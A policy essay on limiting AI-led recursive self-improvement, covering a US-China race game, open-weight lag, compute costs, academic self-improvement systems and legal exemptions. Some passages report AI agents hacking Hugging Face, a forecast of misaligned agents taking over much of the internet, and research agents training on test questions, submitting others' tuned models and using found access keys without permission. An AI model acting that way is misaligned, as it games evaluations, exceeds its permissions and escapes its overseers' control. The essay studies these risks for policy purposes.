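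Salib argues that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to obtain a mutual deal. In the game, a penalty of more than 3 points for racing would make restraint China's better choice whether or not it expected the United States to comply. A real threat might be less effective, because China could respond with threats of its own or decide that a country willing to throttle it would also be willing to break an agreement. Offering China a better position under the deal would avoid that problem, but it would be much harder to win support for in Washington.

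Britain hopes to broker an agreement through the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China. In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was presenting his country as an honest broker. On 30 November he announced that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

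- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham said that AI able to build itself without human control would bring the world to a "dangerous tipping point", but none of the guardrails forbids such AI. The first guardrail could support a ban, because people can't step in if nobody is following the work. Even without a ban, the compact would be useful if the independent checks covered unreleased models in both countries, because each government could then better judge whether the other was complying. Burnham still needs the agreement of a president who has just rejected cooperation with China.

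### What a lead can buy

One reply is that a developer with a lead can slow down without falling behind. If Alder's developer is three months ahead, it can spend those months testing Alder before letting it work on Birch. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that time is more valuable now than it was in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them to prevent such behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

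But a three-month lead gives a developer only three extra months for safety. At half the rival's pace, Alder's developer keeps its lead for six months and does three months' worth of work. At 90% of the rival's pace, it keeps the lead for 30 months and does 27 months' worth. The difference is three months in both cases. A stricter rule uses up the lead faster without gaining more time. Gaining an extra year therefore requires either a one-year lead or rivals that slow down too.

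Amodei's plan includes both coordination with China and continued export controls to protect the American lead in computing power. These aims conflict to some extent. A longer lead gives American developers more time for safety if the talks fail, but it also makes China more likely to see a slowdown as a way to keep China in second place.

Another reply is that if Birch escapes its developer's control, it won't serve any country, so its nationality won't protect anyone. In the game, this means that *x* is large and that winning the race doesn't avoid it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) lends this some support. It reports that Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Amodei points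 to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. He worries that within six to twelve months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His forecast is uncertain, and he has an interest in how governments respond to it. The reply also has a gap, because a government can accept that an uncontrolled system would be a disaster and still race if it expects to control its own system and doubts that its rival can. If the rival is certain to race, restraint achieves nothing in the simple version of the game, however large the harm.

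That last result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger, which is probably wrong. Amodei reports that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so each developer seems to be a separate source of risk. Suppose Alder's developer would add expected harm *y* by racing even if its rival were already racing. Restraint then pays when

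*p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y* > 3

When *x* is 6 and *y* is 1, the necessary trust falls from 50% to 40%. If *y* is above 3, Alder's developer should hold back even if it is sure the rival won't. The case for holding back alone is therefore strongest for developers whose own systems have already escaped control.

The belief that the winner takes everything also makes restraint seem a greater sacrifice. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the story, common in Washington, that whichever country first reaches something like AGI will use it to gain a decisive advantage. If second place is worth nearly as much as first, the 3 points at stake in the game shrink to 1, and with an expected harm of 6, about 17% trust is enough to justify restraint. But if recursive self-improvement is fast, a small early lead might become decisive, so the people most worried about it have the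 most reason both to want a limit and to fear losing the race.

A third reply is that restricting one practice sets a developer back less than stopping all work. Alder's developer could keep selling products, training models and using coding assistants while the law required human approval for large runs. If each approval took 30 days and a generation otherwise took 120, the developer would move at 80% of its rival's pace, and a three-month lead would last 15 months. This reply works well for approval rules and short waits, but less well for a ban on all AI-led research, because that practice is becoming the main source of speed. As agents improve, giving them up will set a developer back further, until the effect is nearly the same as stopping all work.

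### Whether the leaders want to lock out competitors

Critics suspect that leading AI companies want limits in order to keep their lead. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it uses safety rules to slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects the charge. According to Outlook Business, Sacks wrote after the June statement that Anthropic wanted the government "to save us from... you". The AI researcher Gary Marcus doubted that Anthropic wanted a pause at all. He thought it was preparing for its share sale by getting people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take". Giansiracusa, the mathematician who disputes that AI is making a great leap, told Scientific American that there was "Zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk would never agree to one.

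*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a more careful version of the charge. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition, with two profitable quarters in a row and talk of a market worth $30 trillion. He argues that the industry should not police itself, even if Amodei is sincere. This is an objection to letting Anthropic design the rules and decide when they apply, and giving those powers to a public regulator could resolve it. Karpf also notes that Musk and Sam Altman responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, so Giansiracusa was wrong at least about what Musk would say.

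Support for a slowdown extends beyond chief executives. Employees of AI companies have published an open letter calling on governments to pace frontier development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found empirical support for the letter's claim of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research. However, employees often own shares in their companies, so they aren't disinterested either.

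Asking whom a rule would hold back is a better test than guessing at motives. A freeze on the present ranking would suit Anthropic very well. The safeguards that make Claude Fable 5 less useful for other people's work on frontier models also suit it, since its own researchers can still use its best models for that work. But the pretraining delay and the 14-day wait slow down only Anthropic, and Parekh reports that its shares were still up about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that modest restraint may hurt a leading company less than the objection implies.

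Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, proposed a rule in June that would restrict only the leading lab. The lab with the top-ranked model would stop using it for frontier research and open it to everybody else (quoted in Willison, 2026). Howard argued that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, and that the rule would also prevent one company from gaining too much power. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself and would rather open up self-improvement to as many people as possible. But he thinks that if the company with the best model calls for a slowdown, it should start by restricting its own use of that model.

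Howard's rule would slow the frontier but not stop it, and would do more to share power among labs than to gain time. Suppose working without its best model halves a lab's pace. While the top lab is well ahead, the frontier moves at half speed. Once a rival catches up, the two take turns in first place, each working slowly half the time, and the frontier moves at three-quarters of its usual speed. With five labs level with each other, each leads a fifth of the time, and the frontier moves at 90% of its usual speed.

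It would also be easy to evade. A lab could leave its best model unreleased and unranked and keep using it for research. Giving everyone else access would conflict with American policy. In June, according to Goldstein, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. Wide access would also give a powerful model to careless developers as well as careful ones, even though the objection to restrictions began with the fear that careless developers would take the lead.

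Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small version of the first half of Howard's rule. The company has not adopted the second half, which would let competitors use the model for their own frontier research during the wait.

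## Whether restrictions can reach open-weight models and academic research

Most proposed limits on AI-led research assume a developer that regulators can identify and locate, and that has thousands of chips. This leaves out anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and uses it to improve itself or another model. It also leaves out university researchers who publish self-improvement methods, often with the code. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would exempt nearly all of these people because they fall below its spending and revenue thresholds.

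### How long a limit on closed developers would hold

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

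Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for early 2026, and its *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months as of October. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen. Three months is therefore near the low end. None of these figures includes the closed models that companies use internally before release, which are the ones that do the research.

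If a law stopped Alder from working on Birch today, anyone could probably download a model as capable as Alder three to ten months later. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the gap in hacking ability between closed and open models as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare. A limit on closed developers alone would provide similar preparation time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere did. Open weights could shorten the joint pause, because that developer could start from the last Chinese release instead of from nothing.

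How long the gap lasts also depends on how much open developers rely on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. 佘 (2026) recounts in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Chinese developers released no flagship models for about two months after Anthropic and others strengthened their defences against distillation, and that critics took this as proof that the developers depended on it. 佘 considers Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro a counterexample, since it improved despite the defences. A single release is weak evidence either way, because Moonshot could have used answers it already had. If the critics are right, open models will slow down when closed ones do, and a limit will remain effective for longer than the present gap suggests.

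### What a downloader can afford

Near-frontier open models are free to download but not to run. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 H100 chips. Buying those chips would cost more than half a million dollars, but renting them for a day at $3 an hour each costs about $1,300. Many more people can run smaller models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

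The downloader's options then depend on the kind of improvement. The table uses the same rental price and the H100 speed that Scher and colleagues assume. It excludes the costs of salaries, data and failed attempts.

| Work | Computing needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the software around a model | Hours to weeks of model use | $50 to $22,000 |
| Fine-tuning a model of up to 4 billion parameters | One H100 for 10 hours | $30 |
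| Pretraining an open model like Kimi K2.5 of January 2026 | 70,000 H100-days | $5 million |
| Pretraining with 10^26 operations | 1.2 million H100-days | $86 million |

The fine-tuning run performs at most about 3.5 × 10^19 operations, roughly one three-millionth of the 10^26 operations in the larger run. A hobbyist can therefore let an agent improve a small model or its software every night, but can't pretrain a frontier successor.

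Someone who downloads an open-weight model can skip pretraining. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Moonshot used a great deal of reinforcement learning, more than a hobbyist could manage, but a start-up with a few million dollars could attempt something similar on the published weights.

### Where a rule could take hold

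The best time to restrict an open-weight model is before the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. For a model with dangerous abilities, AISI calls the risk of misuse after release "persistent and irreversible". Developers can remove some abilities before release. Maier reports that Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's skill at writing working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the model. Doing the same for skill at AI research would be much harder, because writing code that trains a model is mostly ordinary programming, which customers want. People who download the model could also try to train the skill back in.

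A release rule would also need to apply in China. An American ban would have kept Ergo off the internet, but people could still have downloaded Kimi, a better Chinese model. The White House's current voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Cloud companies know who is paying and how many chips each customer uses, so a law could make them report or refuse anyone who rents thousands of chips for an unapproved run. They would struggle to spot an unapproved experiment that uses a single H100 for ten hours, because it would look like a student's coursework. Controls on chips also restrict work on large models more effectively than work on small ones. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites is barely low enough to prevent a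 private owner from running Kimi K3 in the compressed form above, and it would allow experiments on small models indefinitely.

Sites that host models could remove a file within minutes, which would deter casual users, but anyone who already had a copy could still share it. The sites also have reasons to resist takedowns. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals can. Their disagreement is about hacking, but a takedown meant to limit self-improvement would raise a similar problem by depriving safety researchers of the model along with everyone else.

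### What academics have built

In April 2026 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main AI conferences, hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement in Rio de Janeiro. Tencent and Meta sponsored it, and employees of both helped organise it alongside academics. The abstract in ICLR's programme describes the subject as moving "from thought experiments to deployed AI systems". The 110 papers in ICLR's *Accepted Papers* range widely. Some concern four-legged robots, clinical reasoning or power-system scheduling, and others study how self-improving agents cheat. A law against "research on recursive self-improvement" would affect all of them, although few have much to do with training a frontier model.

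*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known open system that rewrites its own code, built at the University of British Columbia and elsewhere. The system keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it picks one, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants, and gives it the logs of its own tests. The agent proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it still works and can edit code. After 80 rounds, at a cost of about $22,000, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real programming problems, up from 20%.

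The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not change. Zhang and colleagues write that such a system could in principle rewrite the scripts that train a new model, but they left this for later because of the computing it would take. Versions that need less computing have since appeared. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) predicted which edits would help before running them, and their agent scored four to eight percentage points higher than the starting agent on two programming tests. They also cite a system called the Mendel Gödel Machine that reached 78.3% on 60 problems with an open model of only 35 billion parameters. That score alone does not show how much of the performance came from self-rewriting and how much from a better model.

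Other academics let agents do the training. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) give an agent a small untuned model of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one H100, ten hours and a test to prepare the model for, but no starter code or data. In March the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The companies' own tuned versions of the same models score 51.1%. Much of the agent's gain was possible without training, because the untuned models reached 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples.

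Progress since then has been fast. *TrainExplorer* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba and several Beijing institutions, reports 39.0% with the open-weight GLM-5.2 under the same limits. In its system, one agent proposes a change, another carries it out, and a third compares the result with the previous attempt. They change one component at a time, which shows what helped. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using the company's own coding tool, scored 36.2%. The difference is no larger than the variation Rank and colleagues saw between repeated runs of some earlier agents, but it suggests that good software can make up for a weaker model.

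These agents do real training, and on narrow targets they can beat professionals. One agent tuned a Google model to score 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But the agent was preparing its model only for that test, while Google's version was meant for many uses. Kimi K3 is also at least 700 times the size of the models the agents trained. The experiments show that AI can carry out one stage of building a successor on a small scale, but not that the resulting model is any better at AI research.

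### Four ways to exempt small projects

Legislators who want to restrict frontier developers without stopping such work need an exemption. Three invented projects show where the obvious ones lead:

- A university laboratory owns eight H100s. Its agents train small models in runs of up to 10^21 operations, and it publishes everything.
- A start-up has $30 million from investors and no revenue. It rents 1,000 H100s for 60 days, enough for 5 × 10^24 operations, at a cost of about $4.3 million. Its agents direct the work, and it keeps the weights secret.
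- Volunteers connect 2,000 home computers that together equal 200 H100s. In 100 days they put 1.7 × 10^24 operations into further training of Kimi, under the direction of agents, and publish the result. The project has no budget.

| Exempt if | University laboratory | Start-up | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run is below 10^24 operations | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Revenue is below $500 million | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
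| The run costs less than $1 million | Exempt | Not exempt | Exempt, with no bill to count |
| The weights are public under an open licence | Exempt | Not exempt until it publishes | Exempt |
| The work is safety or basic research | Depends on the project | Probably not exempt | Depends on who decides |

Revenue is the easiest of these to check and the least related to the danger. A revenue threshold spares small companies paperwork, which is a sensible aim for a law about reports and audits. In a limit on AI-led training, it would exempt companies that sell little, leaving the same gap as in the Kill Switch Act. A spending limit is more likely to cover the start-up, but it would miss the volunteers because their electricity costs are spread across 2,000 households.

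Exempting models released under an open licence would give developers a reason to publish their weights, which cannot be undone. A start-up whose new model fell under the law could avoid it by putting the weights online. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, limits this incentive by withdrawing most of its open-source relief from models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24, which is below that threshold, but rates it within two points of GPT-5, which it roughly estimates took eleven times as many operations.

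Exempting research by type fits the purpose best in theory, but the same experiment can belong to several types. In *SAHOO*, an ICLR workshop paper, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had an open model with 8 billion parameters improve its answers to 189 tasks over up to 20 rounds, while a monitor checked whether it was drifting from its goals. Code quality rose by 18.3%. Truthfulness rose by only 3.8%, and the truthfulness tasks produced all 170 violations of the monitor's rules, more than half of them fabrications. The paper gives conflicting figures for how many tasks stabilized, so its results need repeating. The experiment is plainly safety research, but it is also research on making self-improvement work for longer.

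Exempting universities as institutions would be simpler, but companies could then leave restricted experiments to their university partners, as Alibaba could with its partners on *TrainExplorer*.

Counting operations separates the three projects most sensibly, even though better methods weaken any such limit by reducing the compute needed. Downloaded models need a separate rule. If the count includes Kimi's original training, an afternoon of fine-tuning would count as a frontier run, but if it doesn't, the start-up can get close to the frontier with a small fraction of the operations. The draft treaty's separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training is a reasonable answer. It equals 1,200 H100-days, or about $86,000 of rented computing, which would stop the volunteers and leave the university laboratory plenty of room. However, few lawmakers would want to enforce the limit against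 2,000 households, as they would then have to.

### Whether the research should be open

Restrictions on publishing, such as those in Article VIII of the draft treaty, would go further than any limit on training runs. American courts considered a similar restriction in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes and Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish his code. In 1999 an appeals panel held that such source code was protected speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision, so the ruling is suggestive but not binding.

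Academic freedom also has practical value, because if only companies may study AI-led training, regulators will have to rely on them for evidence about it. Rank and colleagues found agents training on the test questions, submitting a model someone else had already tuned, and using access keys they had come across to generate data without permission. Companies may see the same behaviour in their own research and have little reason to publish it.

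The risk of concentrated power is another reason for openness. Six of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues worried that whoever first automates AI research could get far ahead of everyone else. Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison, goes furthest and wants self-improvement research opened up "as much as possible".

The case against openness is that large developers read the same papers. According to Turing Post, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks frontier labs are probably already running highly automated experiments on small models, the scale at which universities work. Agents can use the papers too. *TrainExplorer* draws its training strategies from a library of more than 300 published papers, and in a test on the smallest model, its score fell from 37.8% to 32.5% when the planning stage that draws on them was removed. Somebody else's agent can therefore use a method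 within months of a university publishing it to help its peers.

How much this adds to the danger is uncertain. Methods developed on small models don't always work on large ones, as Anthropic found with its supervision experiment. Three of the interviewed researchers doubted that companies could keep such methods secret, because employees change jobs and others make the same discoveries. The leading companies also have their own unpublished methods, so a ban on publication might delay them only slightly and hurt outsiders more.

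Howard's position is strongest if the main danger is a single company with too much power. It is weaker if the danger is losing control of a system, because an accident becomes more likely as more people run self-improvement loops. If five developers each have a 2% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one is about 10%. With 500 groups at 0.1% each, it is 39%. The small groups' accidents should also be less serious while their models are weak, but this will be less true as open models improve.

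Openness also spreads power less than Howard hopes, because a company with a hundred thousand chips can do far more with a published method than a university with eight. Giving universities access to large public computing clusters would address that inequality more directly than publication does. It would also concentrate their largest runs in a few places where regulators could see them.
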